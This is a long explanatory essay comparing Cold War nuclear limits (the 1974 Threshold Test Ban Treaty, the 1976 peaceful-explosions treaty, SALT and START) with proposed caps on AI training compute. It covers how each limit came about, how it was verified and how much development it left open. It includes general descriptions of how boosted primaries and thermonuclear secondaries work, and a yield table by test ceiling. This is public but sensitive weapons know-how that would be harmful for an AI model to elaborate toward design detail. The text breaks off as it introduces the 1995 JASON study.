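# Nuclear test yield thresholds and warhead limits as precedents for AI compute caps

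## What do a yield threshold, a warhead limit and a compute cap each limit?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on two kinds of numerical limit for nuclear weapons. A yield threshold capped the energy that any single nuclear test could release; the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set it at 150 kilotons. The other kind capped the forces each side could hold, which the two governments negotiated through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) that followed. People who want to slow or halt AI development now propose similar limits. A per-run cap would limit the computation used to train any one AI system. An aggregate compute limit would restrict the total computing capacity that a company or a state may hold or use.

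A yield threshold and a per-run compute cap both restrict the size of a single event, but not how often such events happen or what anyone owns. The 1974 treaty allowed a government to test at 149 kilotons every week and build as many warheads as it could pay for. Limits on holdings, in contrast, do not restrict the size of a test. SALT and START restricted launchers (missile silos, submarine tubes and bombers). A ceiling on launchers alone did not determine the number of warheads, because one missile could carry several, each aimed at its own target (MIRVs). START also limited accountable warheads, meaning the number that a treaty's counting rule assigns to a missile or bomber, regardless of how many it actually carries. Warheads in storage were not counted, so these agreements never limited total stockpiles.

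The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects smarter-than-human AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, has drafted a treaty to prevent that. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the text and commentary. Article IV prohibits training runs above a fixed size, and a note on precedent cites both the 1974 treaty and START. MIRI claims that the 150-kiloton ceiling was meant to hinder the further development of larger "city buster" warheads, at least somewhat, and that it did so. It also claims that the 1991 START treaty's limits on stockpiles and delivery systems required each side to phase out more than four thousand warheads, and it takes this as precedent for setting a threshold below what states already have.

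The drafters' footnote describes the START limit differently, as one on deployed warheads. START is also a slightly odd example for a note on training runs, since it restricted holdings. The drafters use it there only as an example of a ceiling lower than existing levels. START fits better in Article V, which covers chips, where they borrow its exchange of site data and its inspections. MIRI's *Summary* of a fuller version, which the institute's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025, also lists both precedents.

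The main treaties, by year of signature:

- 1963: the Limited Test Ban Treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Underground tests remained legal.
- 1972: SALT I froze the number of launchers for strategic ballistic missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, from the same talks, limited defences against them.
- 1974: the Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. It entered into force only on 11 December 1990, according to the Arms Control Association.
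- 1976: the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty extended the same ceiling to explosions for civil purposes, such as excavation.
- 1979: SALT II set ceilings on launchers, with lower ones for missiles carrying MIRVs. It never entered into force.
- 1991: START I, in force from 1994, reduced launchers and accountable warheads.
- 1996: the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it is not in force.
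- 2010: New START set lower ceilings on deployed warheads and launchers. Its term ended in February 2026.

No treaty on this list ended American nuclear testing. Testing stopped with a nine-month moratorium that began in October 1992 and that later presidents extended. In 1995 President Clinton decided to seek a test ban with a zero-yield standard, which forbids any experiment that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. American laboratories developed their methods for maintaining warheads without nuclear explosions during this period. Under the earlier 150-kiloton ceiling, they were still allowed to set off nuclear explosions and continued to do so.

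### Kilotons, tests and the inside of a warhead

Yield is the energy a nuclear explosion releases. A kiloton (kt) is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, about 4.2 trillion joules. The 1974 ceiling of 150 kt was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, which was roughly 15 kt. The largest warheads of the period yielded several megatons, or thousands of kilotons.

Most warheads in the American and Russian arsenals are thermonuclear and work in two stages. The first stage, the primary, is a fission bomb. Chemical explosives squeeze a hollow shell of plutonium until a chain reaction starts, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. The energy this produces blows the plutonium apart before most of its nuclei have split. To split more of them, designers use a technique called boosting, in which they put a few grams of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of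 hydrogen, inside the shell. The first fissions heat this gas until it fuses, and the fusion releases a burst of fast neutrons that split far more of the plutonium. The fusion adds little energy directly, but it lets a small, light primary reach a yield that would otherwise need a much heavier one.

The primary ignites the secondary, a separate package of fusion fuel and usually uranium inside the same casing. X-rays from the primary reach the secondary before the blast does and compress it until it burns. In a large weapon, most of the yield comes from the secondary, so a 150 kt ceiling restricts full-power tests of large secondaries. The ceiling would have to be much lower to restrict work on primaries.

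Governments tested mainly to develop new weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a 2008 briefing for US legislators, also lists safety, weapons physics, confidence in the existing stockpile and the certification of modified designs as reasons for testing. Tests also kept scientists and engineers in practice and made the deterrent more credible to adversaries. The technical argument for a full explosion is that the parts of a warhead interact. Engineers can test an electronic component on a bench as often as necessary, but compression, fission, boosting and the ignition of the secondary follow one another in a single event. Critics of a test ban argue that nobody can predict the whole from measurements of the parts. Supporters answer that computer models now fit a vast body of data, including past tests. Critics reply that fitting a model to old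 results is easier than predicting a new one.

The Congressional Research Service quotes Robert Peurifoy, a former vice president of Sandia National Laboratories, on the scale of that data. He said the United States had carried out perhaps 1,000 yield tests in forty or so years. Perhaps 100 of them were successful tests of the eight or so warhead types then in the stockpile, or about a dozen for each type.

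### Training runs, chips and algorithms

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and a training run is the process that adjusts them, step by step, until the model performs better. The measure of the work involved is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For language models a standard rule of thumb puts the total at about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

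training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

Developers train models in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. MIRI's drafters treat both stages as training runs, and they count any further training of a model that predates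 the treaty as post-training.

Large runs need clusters of AI chips, specialised processors that sit in one place or have links fast enough to work on one job together. The usual yardstick for a cluster is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, which is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips are therefore a holding and a training run is an event, and time connects the two:

FLOP available ≈ H100-equivalents × 10¹⁵ × seconds of use

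A per-run cap limits the size of each run but not the number of runs. Sixteen H100s at full speed take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that speed, a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, enough for about three thousand runs just within the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft. If it doubles its chips, it can do six thousand runs and still comply. Real clusters run well below their rated speed, so the actual numbers would be lower, but doubling the chips would still double the runs. If the law limited chips instead, the company could not expand its cluster, but it could still do a larger run by taking longer, since a job that occupies the cluster for ten months is ten times the size of one that occupies it for one month.

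The number of warheads a state owns does not limit the yield of its next test, but a low enough ceiling on the number of chips does limit the size of a training run, because few developers would wait ten years for one to finish. MIRI's drafters would therefore allow only small clusters outside monitored facilities, so that a prohibited run on unmonitored chips would be too slow to be feasible.

Some recent proposals fit neither category. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a rule that companies use a minimum share of their computing capacity, for example 70%, to serve outside customers, which leaves less for research however many chips they own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that AI companies each adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This would limit a result of training instead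 of an input to it. As Kaplan points out in reply, pretraining loss does not measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

### Why research beneath a cap is the central question

A compute cap restricts capability less as training algorithms become more efficient, and their efficiency has risen quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the fuller version of MIRI's draft, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years, so a cap that forbids it now could allow it then. Single advances can also exceed the yearly average, and the paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's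 language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own.

Recent evidence suggests that frontier models need less computation than outsiders had supposed. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ FLOP, counting post-training. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, was more cautious, noting that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more and arguing that what matters is how much computation the dangerous capabilities need.

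The worry is greater if AI systems do the research. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes several feedback loops that could drive one. The software loop, in which AI improves training algorithms, post-training methods, synthetic data and the use of computation when answering, is the one that matters for a per-run cap. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software improvements alone might raise performance dramatically on existing hardware, in reply to sceptics' common objection that nobody can build better chips fast enough to sustain an explosion. A software-driven intelligence explosion would need no additional chips, and it might need no training run above the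 cap either.

Whether a software-driven intelligence explosion could happen depends heavily on how much computation researchers need for the experiments they use to find and check new algorithms. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the limited data suggest that such an explosion is not possible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. It is unclear whether they must. If small experiments are enough, a per-run cap leaves most of the research untouched, but if useful experiments have to approach frontier scale, the cap restrains research as well as the finished models. According to the same paper, the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. In November 2026, an independent monitoring group found that Anthropic was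 developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026).

MIRI argues that a cap on each training run is not enough. According to Scher and colleagues, if an agreement limits only computing power or only algorithms, AI will keep improving through the other, so their draft agreement also prohibits some research. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty restricted explosions above 150 kilotons but did not prohibit research, so weapons laboratories could still study whatever they could below that threshold.

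## Where did the 150-kiloton ceiling come from, and what did it stop?

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on 150 kilotons at a summit in Moscow in the summer of 1974. Brezhnev had proposed a threshold in March, when Henry Kissinger, Nixon's secretary of state, visited to prepare the summit, as Kissinger recounts in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*. The figure came out of bargaining, much of it inside Washington, and nobody involved seems to have derived it from the physics of warheads.

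### Bargaining over the number

Before Kissinger left for Moscow in March, Jan Lodal compared the possible limits on testing for him in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. Lodal called a threshold "essentially a cosmetic agreement with little real significance". Most American strategic research went into missiles and bombers and little into warheads, and accuracy mattered more than yield for most systems. Lodal also expected only small gains in yield for a given weight. He thought a threshold would tend to make engineers build future weapons around existing warheads, but he did not think this would do much harm. He suggested proposing one only if Kissinger needed an initiative for political reasons.

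The people who built the warheads took the threshold more seriously. Ernest Graves, an Army general who then ran the military side of the Atomic Energy Commission, recalled in an oral history that the first proposal was for 50 kt. He asked the weapons laboratories to study it, and they concluded that a limit that low would seriously hamper improvements in design. They argued that if designers could get the same yield from a warhead of half the weight, the missile carrying it could be smaller and cheaper, saving many times what the tests cost. Graves credited this lobbying with raising the threshold to 150 kt.

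Documents from the time support Graves on the direction of the pressure but not on the starting figure. Kissinger (1974), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, told the agencies in June that the threshold must be at least 100 kt. The 50 kt figure may have been an earlier staff idea, since Lodal, in a March memorandum, considered a threshold at seismic magnitude 4.5, which he equated with 5 to 50 kt depending on how hard the ground was. The military preferred a looser limit. The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission (1974), in *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban*, asked for a threshold at magnitude 5.8, with five tests a year above it for a limited period.

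Timerbaev (2007), a Soviet diplomat, gives a rather different account in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*. In three weeks of talks, the delegations finished the text but left the yield limit blank. The Soviet weapons and defence ministries had wanted a sliding quota, with one or two explosions a year above a megaton, three or four at 500 kt, and so on downwards. The American delegation would not discuss numbers. Ten years later, William Hyland, a former Kissinger aide, told people at an embassy reception that the US military had wanted 600 kt. Kissinger thought this far too high and agreed on 200 kt with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister. He then decided that 200 was also too high and had Nixon propose 150. Gromyko held out for 200 until Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told him to sit down and listen.

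According to Graves, weapons officials pushed the threshold up from 50 kt, while Hyland says Kissinger brought it down from 600 kt. Both accounts could be true of different months, but both are late recollections, and Timerbaev was not in the room for the final decision. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the summit confirms the last step, in which the American side proposed a single threshold of 150 kt and Brezhnev accepted it as "a big concession on our part". He had wanted a complete ban, or at least a public promise of one, because he thought a partial limit would look like a continued arms race.

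Many supporters of a test ban thought the same. The Federation of American Scientists, or FAS (1974), had expected a threshold of about 15 kt at worst. It rejected the treaty and urged both governments to reopen the talks.

### Testing before the deadline

The negotiators settled on 31 March 1976 for the treaty to take effect, nearly 21 months after the signing. In his June memorandum, Kissinger had ordered the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department to plan a programme that would complete all essential testing above 100 kt by 1 January 1976. The military had asked for July 1976 or later. Graves remembered insisting on 18 months, which fits the January date better than the final one. He also remembered winning extra money for an accelerated programme of high-yield tests. The laboratories had trouble finishing it, but he judged it a success overall.

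The US Energy Department's public register of tests, which gives many yields only as ranges, lists several large explosions from those months. Kasseri in October 1975, Muenster in January 1976 and Fontina in February 1976 each released between 200 kt and a megaton. Colby released between 500 kt and a megaton on 14 March 1976, and Pool released 200 to 500 kt three days later, two weeks before the deadline. Timerbaev counts seven American and 18 Soviet tests above 150 kt in the five years from 1969 to 1973. The deadline therefore probably caused a burst of tests above 150 kt before the limit took effect.

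### What the treaty required

In the treaty, each side accepted the ceiling and promised to continue negotiating towards a complete ban. Each also promised to keep the number of its tests "to a minimum", a phrase from Brezhnev's proposal at the summit, but neither side put a figure on it. The United States averaged about 20 tests a year between 1970 and 1985, according to von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987), in *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*.

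Each country would check the other with its own instruments. To help, a protocol confined weapon tests to named sites and required both sides to exchange data on the sites' boundaries and geology (Ford Library, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, 1976). For calibration, they also had to disclose the yields of two past or future explosions in each geologically distinct area. These yields had to be as close to 150 kt as possible, and at least 15 kt.

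Designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so a test planned for 149 kt may come out at 160. The two governments dealt with this through an oral understanding. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* set out the American version in 1976. One or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations about them. Scowcroft instructed the American ambassador not to say how large a slight breach could be. The memorandum also confirmed that American laboratories would test at design yields right up to 150 kt. If prediction errors fall evenly on both sides, a test designed for exactly 150 kt will exceed the ceiling about half the time. Scowcroft reminded the agencies that they still had to give the White House measures to make this less likely.

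### How seismologists estimate yield

An underground explosion sends a pressure wave through the Earth, and stations thousands of kilometres away record it. A seismologist measures how far the wave moves the ground, corrects for distance, takes the logarithm and averages the results from many stations. This gives a magnitude, in which each whole unit stands for ten times as much ground motion. A formula fitted to explosions of known yield then converts magnitude into yield:

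magnitude ≈ a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The difficulty is that the constant *a* differs between test sites. Hard or water-soaked rock passes on more of the explosion's energy than dry, porous rock. The wave also loses more energy travelling through the hot rock deep beneath Nevada than through the old, cold rock beneath Kazakhstan. Seismologists now put *a* at about 4.45 for Shagan River, the main Soviet site for large tests, and nearer 4.1 for Nevada. A 150 kt explosion therefore registers about 6.1 at Shagan River but only about 5.7 in Nevada. Applying the Nevada constant to the Soviet explosion would give roughly 440 kt, almost three times its true yield.

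The Pentagon's idea of a threshold at magnitude 5.8 was flawed because, by these numbers, it would have allowed about 185 kt in Nevada but only about 63 kt at Shagan River. A threshold in kilotons treats both countries alike, but it requires each side to know the other's geology. Kissinger's June memorandum accepted a kiloton threshold only on that condition.

Even with the right value of *a*, yield estimates scatter. Because the formula multiplies the logarithm of the yield by 0.75, an error of about 0.23 in magnitude doubles or halves the estimated yield, and two explosions of equal yield at the same site can differ by that much. This is the "factor of two" in the debates of the 1980s. A true 150 kt test could occasionally look like 300 kt or 75 kt. This scatter averages out over many tests, but an error in *a* remains because it shifts every estimate for the site in the same direction.

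### The charge of Soviet cheating

American critics began to allege Soviet violations almost as soon as the limit took effect. The fullest early statement is *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), from the conservative Heritage Foundation. It reports that American instruments began to show Soviet tests well above the ceiling in 1976. The following year, the Carter White House ordered intelligence agencies to adjust for differences between the two countries' geology, which roughly halved the estimates and brought them within the limit. Within a year, the Soviet explosions nearly doubled in size. Heritage counted 15 tests since 1978 that appeared to be substantially above 150 kt, even after the correction.

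The doubling is the strongest part of this case, because waves from the same site follow the same path, so comparisons between them are reliable. However, a doubling from 75 to 150 kt looks the same on a seismograph as one from 150 to 300, and only the true value of *a* could separate the two. Heritage chose the second reading because it thought Moscow would never have tested at half the permitted yield for almost three years, a judgement about Soviet behaviour that seismology could not confirm. A government unsure how precisely it could hit a yield, or how the Americans would read the result, could plausibly have started cautiously. The Reagan administration nevertheless told Congress in 1984 that a number of Soviet tests were a likely violation. Four years later the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's technical advisory body, concluded that the overall pattern of estimates fitted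 a Soviet limit of 150 kt.

The treaty provided for calibration shots as a partial remedy, but the two sides would exchange the data from them only when they exchanged instruments of ratification. Washington would not ratify because it could not measure Soviet yields well enough, so it did not get the data that would have helped it measure them better. Heritage did not think the data would help, since the Soviet Union could report false yields. It favoured an American proposal to measure explosions at the test site.

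For this, a technician lowers an electrical cable into the hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the changing length of the intact part shows how fast the shock is travelling. A larger explosion drives a faster shock. The cable sits within metres of the bomb, so only the nearby rock affects the reading, and inspectors can sample that rock.

Moscow rejected such measurements at weapon test sites for years, then changed its position in the late 1980s. In August 1988 teams from both countries measured an explosion in Nevada, and in September they measured one at Shagan River. These Joint Verification Experiments could not directly measure the disputed tests of the 1970s, but they gave seismologists a Soviet explosion of known yield against which to check old recordings from the same site. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet*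 (2017) credits their success with clearing the way for ratification. The final verification rules let each side use the cable method for any test planned above 50 kt and send inspectors for any above 35 kt.

Politics had added to the delay. President Ford sent the treaty to the Senate in 1976, and President Carter left it there while he pursued a comprehensive ban. According to the Congressional Research Service, Reagan refused to ratify it without better verification and opened talks on new protocols in 1987. George H. W. Bush completed the talks, the Senate approved the treaty in 1990, and it entered into force that December. Kissinger later blamed the early failure on indifference at home, in contrast to the hostility toward SALT.

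Both governments applied the limit before ratification. They had announced that they would respect 150 kt, and *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* adds that a state that has signed a treaty and not renounced it is legally obliged to refrain from acts that would defeat its purpose. The ceiling therefore governed testing for more than sixteen years, although it was not formally in force for almost fifteen of them. American testing ended less than two years after ratification.

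### What happened to large warheads

American designers kept testing but reduced their largest explosions to stay under the ceiling. Von Hippel and colleagues reproduce the distribution of American yields from 1980 to 1984, which has two peaks. The peak between 5 and 15 kt probably comes mostly from tests of primaries. They attribute the other, at higher yields, to the treaty.

The ceiling ended full-yield tests of weapons above 150 kt, but the United States still put new ones into service. In 1979 it began to deploy a warhead of about 335 kt on its Minuteman III missiles. It added the B83 bomb, with a yield of up to 1.2 megatons (eight times the ceiling), in 1983, a 300 kt warhead for the MX missile in 1986, and a warhead of about 475 kt for the Trident II submarine missile at the end of the decade.

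Designers could certify such weapons because the ceiling left most of the parts testable. They could fire the primary at its full yield, which von Hippel and colleagues estimated was typically under 15 kt, and test a version of the secondary that released only part of its energy. For the rest, they relied on calculation and earlier full-yield tests, including those from the rush before the deadline. Heritage complained that the MX and Trident II had to use older, less advanced designs because only those had been tested at full yield, and that small changes to a design could alter its performance. It also pointed out that nobody could fix a fault in a large stockpiled weapon if resolving it required a test above 150 kt.

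Some evidence supports MIRI's claim that the ceiling was meant to hinder larger "city buster" warheads, at least somewhat, and did. The Ford administration told the public in 1976 that the treaty would significantly reduce the explosive force of new warheads. In 1983, two senior managers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, quoted by Heritage, argued that warhead design had reached a plateau because of the treaty's limits, even though designers still had plenty of new things to try. Weapons designers had a motive to exaggerate how much the treaty restricted them. Still, when advocates of larger weapons complain that a ceiling has forced them back to old designs, it has presumably hindered them to some degree.

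Other evidence makes the effect look small. According to Timerbaev, both countries had essentially finished developing their highest-yield warheads by the early 1970s, and this was what made a ceiling acceptable. The military was also losing interest in very high yields. A standard measure of a warhead's power to destroy a missile silo is

yield^(2/3) ÷ (miss distance)²

so halving the miss distance does as much good as multiplying the yield by eight. With guidance improving quickly, designers had good reason to make warheads smaller, treaty or no treaty. The effect on Soviet designers is harder to judge. Lodal admitted that American analysts had lost track of Soviet progress in warhead research once testing moved underground in 1963.

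Lodal expected a complete test ban, and probably a threshold, to inhibit a new generation of accurate warheads for destroying hardened military targets, so "city buster" is also the wrong name for what the treaty hindered. Heritage objected to the treaty on the same ground ten years later. Lodal also cited an American study which found that even a complete ban would make no real difference, through the 1970s, to the number of Soviet citizens a retaliatory strike could kill. As for motive, Graves remembered Nixon looking for dramatic agreements with Moscow to draw attention away from Watergate, and Timerbaev stresses both sides' wish to strengthen détente. MIRI's "at least somewhat" is defensible if it means that the ceiling kept designers from testing new high-yield weapons at full yield. The record does not support the stronger reading that the treaty stopped such weapons or turned the arsenals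 towards smaller ones.

### Adding up explosions: the 1976 treaty

The 1974 treaty left out peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in both countries had used to stimulate gas fields and dig craters. The Americans had lost interest by then. They had carried out 27 such explosions between 1961 and 1973, by Timerbaev's count, and found them unprofitable. The Soviet programme was still growing and reached 124 by 1988. At the summit Brezhnev spoke of using nuclear explosions to join two rivers and open up copper deposits.

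A nuclear device for digging a canal works much like a warhead, so a state could have tested a 300 kt warhead and claimed the test was for engineering. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* (Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, 1974) reported a fairly solid consensus among American agencies against any peaceful explosion above 150 kt, and considerable opposition in Congress to a treaty that allowed one. The Soviet Union had to accept the same ceiling for each device. Canals posed a further problem because the efficient way to dig one is to bury a row of charges and fire them together, and their combined yield might far exceed 150 kt.

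The negotiators solved this by defining a group explosion and giving it a separate limit. Two or more explosions form a group if no more than five seconds separate each one from the next and if straight lines of at most 40 kilometres can link the places where they are buried. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty then set three rules:

- No single explosion may exceed 150 kt.
- A group may exceed 150 kt in total only if the other side can identify each explosion in it and determine its yield.
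- No group may exceed 1,500 kt in total.

The second rule exists because distant seismographs register only the combined signal of a group, so ten 50 kt charges could look like a single illegal 500 kt one. The treaty therefore gave the other country the right to send observers and put measuring cables down every hole for any group totaling more than 150 kt. If the total exceeded 500 kt, the observers could also set up seismic stations around the site. The Soviet Union had never before agreed to inspections of this kind on its territory.

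The 1,500 kt limit on group explosions was a compromise. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*, from February 1975, show that Kissinger wanted limits of 150 kt for single explosions and 500 kt for a group. Nixon had already told the Soviet side that larger excavation blasts might be acceptable with adequate inspection, and Kissinger refused to go back on that. Fred Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, suggested allowing clusters of smaller charges instead. The final limit was three times the group limit Kissinger had wanted, and allowed ten charges of 150 kt each.

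The rule adds up the yields of explosions only if they are close together in both time and space. Ten charges could form one group while spread over 360 kilometres and 45 seconds. With six seconds between charges, each would count as a separate explosion and the 1,500 kt limit would not apply. This did little to undermine the rule's purpose, which was to stop anyone from hiding a large explosion among small ones, because each charge would still have to stay under 150 kt. A compute cap would need a similar definition of when two training runs count as one.

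For weapon tests, the verification protocol of 1990 was much stricter. It treated explosions that occurred within a tenth of a second, inside a circle two kilometres across, as a single test and applied the 150 kt ceiling to their combined yield. Neither treaty added up yields over a month or a year. Lodal had considered an annual quota in March 1974 and concluded that it would be very hard to verify, because a country could fire several devices at once and make them look like one test. The quota would have had to count cumulative seismic magnitude as well as the number of tests, which would have rewarded the country best at muffling explosions in soft ground or underground cavities.

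## How much weapons development is possible below a given yield?

The 150-kiloton ceiling left most weapons development open because the steps that designers found hardest to predict happen at much lower yields. Von Hippel and colleagues found that a primary becomes hot enough for boosting to take hold at about 1 kt, and hot enough to ignite a large secondary at about 10 kt. They worked from public data and simple physics, but several reviewers assured them that the secret literature did not contradict their basic conclusions.

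A yield ceiling restrains weapons development only if it is below the yield at which the decisive step occurs. The 1974 ceiling was fifteen times the yield of a primary that can ignite a large secondary, so it ruled out only the full burn of the secondary, which was rarely the source of problems. A Los Alamos official quoted by von Hippel and colleagues said that the large majority of reliability problems in American warheads had involved boosting, which laboratory experiments could not predict accurately. For a per-run compute cap, the comparable figure is the size of the experiments that AI researchers need.

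### What each ceiling leaves open

Several public studies have worked out what a country could learn from tests of different sizes. *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (National Academy of Sciences, 2002) sorts the possibilities by yield and by a country's previous testing experience. *The Effects of Nuclear Test-ban Regimes on Third-generation-weapon Innovation* (Fenstermacher, 1990) has a similar list for thresholds from zero to 150 kt. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995), a study for the US government, covers the lowest yields. The table combines these studies' conclusions with those of von Hippel and colleagues and assumes a country with long experience of testing.

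| Ceiling | What designers can test | What development stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kt | Primaries at full yield; secondaries up to the ceiling, and larger ones at reduced yield | New thermonuclear warheads, apparently including some rated above a megaton |
| About 10 kt | Many primaries at or near full yield; small secondaries | New primaries, low-yield thermonuclear weapons and reliability tests |
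| 1 kt | The start of boosting, but not the full yield of a typical primary | Complete weapons of about 1 kt; partial development of larger primaries |
| 500 tons | Ignition and first burn of the boost gas | Checks on rebuilt primaries; small battlefield weapons |
| 100 tons | Fission before boosting begins | Very small fission weapons; weak evidence about larger ones |
| Hydronuclear (about four pounds) | The first moments of a chain reaction, in a heavily altered primary | Safety checks; possibly a fission weapon of about 10 tons |
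| Zero | Materials and implosions, without a self-sustaining chain reaction | Upkeep of tested warheads; simple, heavy fission weapons |

Fenstermacher infers the point about megaton warheads from the B83 bomb. This evidence is slightly weak because the bomb's designers may have used results from full-yield tests done before the 1976 deadline.

A country with testing experience can learn more from a small explosion because it has old results to compare it with. The National Academy of Sciences committee judged that Russia could develop a 10-ton weapon with reasonable confidence from tests yielding only kilograms. But a country that had never fired a primary at full yield could not rely on a partial test of one. A country that has done almost no testing can build a crude fission weapon without a test, as the United States did with the Hiroshima bomb, but the committee thought it would need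 tests of a kiloton or more to develop boosted weapons, and larger ones for most thermonuclear weapons.

The lowest useful yield can therefore fall as designers learn more. Fenstermacher expected this to happen with "third-generation" weapons, such as X-ray lasers powered by a nuclear explosion. A 1 kt ceiling would greatly inhibit work on them while their physics remained poorly understood, but low-yield tests might become much more useful once designers had understood the details and made the devices more efficient.

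A low ceiling also gives laboratories a reason to invest in the tests it still permits. Fenstermacher describes a plan, under study at Livermore since 1981, for an underground chamber that could contain explosions of up to 300 tons with little seismic signal. The chamber would have cost several hundred million dollars and allowed about one test a week, when a single ordinary underground test cost $10 million to $70 million. He worried that opponents of a complete ban would push for such a chamber if the superpowers spent a long time under an interim 1 kt treaty.

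### A 1-kiloton ceiling with a quota

In 1987, von Hippel and colleagues proposed a treaty that would have banned tests above 1 kt, except for about one a year at 5 to 15 kt. The U.S. House of Representatives voted in 1986 and 1987 to withhold money for American tests above 1 kt if the Soviet Union observed the same limit and accepted monitoring stations on its territory. Neither House measure became law. A Senate version included a small quota for tests of up to 15 kt.

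The proposal rested on a comparison between the official reasons for testing and what the tests did. The Reagan administration argued that it had to keep testing to make sure American weapons were safe, secure, reliable and effective. But between 1970 and 1985, the government attributed only eight explosions to correcting defects in stockpiled weapons. Von Hippel and colleagues guessed that a similar number had gone into finding out how serious a suspected defect was. Together, these reliability tests made up about one of every twenty tests, or one a year. Engineers found most defects by taking warheads apart and inspecting them.

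Most of the other tests were for new weapons, and many of those probably tested primaries at 5 to 15 kt, a tenth of the legal limit or less. The primary accounts for much of the weight of most thermonuclear warheads, so designers who wanted lighter warheads kept working on it. A ceiling had to be below 5 kt to slow them down.

The quota was meant to answer the objection about reliability. One test a year at the full yield of a typical primary would let the laboratories continue reliability testing at the existing rate. The 1 kt limit would also permit most tests of how well military equipment survives a nuclear explosion, because equipment 40 metres from a 1 kt explosion receives about the same intensity of radiation as equipment 500 metres from a 150 kt one.

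A government could have spent its quota on new weapons instead, but it would not have got far. Certifying even a modestly improved version of an existing warhead took about ten tests, or a decade at one test a year. Von Hippel and colleagues thought a country might still make slow progress on weapons of up to perhaps 30 kt. The quota worked because it limited the number of large tests as well as their size, which the 1974 treaty did not do in any enforceable way.

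Some former weapons officials found these numbers reasonable. Harold Brown, who directed Livermore and later served as defence secretary, said he could support a few tests a year at 10 to 15 kt with all others limited to 1 or 2 kt. Harold Agnew had written in 1977, when he directed Los Alamos, that tests below about 5 or 10 kt could do little to improve, rather than maintain, the American strategic position. Other insiders thought keeping warheads reliable required more testing than the proposal allowed. A Livermore official reported that more than a third of the designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958 had developed reliability problems, and that nuclear tests had helped find or fix three-quarters of these. Two former designers, Jack Rosengren and Ray Kidder, argued for years over whether such cases showed a need for testing. Von Hippel and colleagues admitted that outsiders could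 not settle the matter from the fragments of information that were public.

They also conceded that under any low threshold, designers could still develop exotic weapons of less than a kiloton and study physics that would help them build larger ones if the treaty collapsed. To prevent this, Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped to design the first hydrogen bomb, wanted to allow only releases of nuclear energy small enough to be safe inside an occupied building. A low threshold would also be hard to police because each side would have to measure small yields accurately. If either side could not, the two governments would end up in the kind of dispute they were already having over the 150 kt limit.

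### The case for 500 tons

By 1995 the United States had stopped testing and was negotiating a comprehensive ban, and officials had to decide whether the ban should allow very small explosions. The government put the question to JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise it on defence. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, led a panel of fourteen that included Garwin, Freeman Dyson and Robert Peurifoy, a former Sandia vice president. The panel had access to classified data on every type of warhead the government planned to keep.

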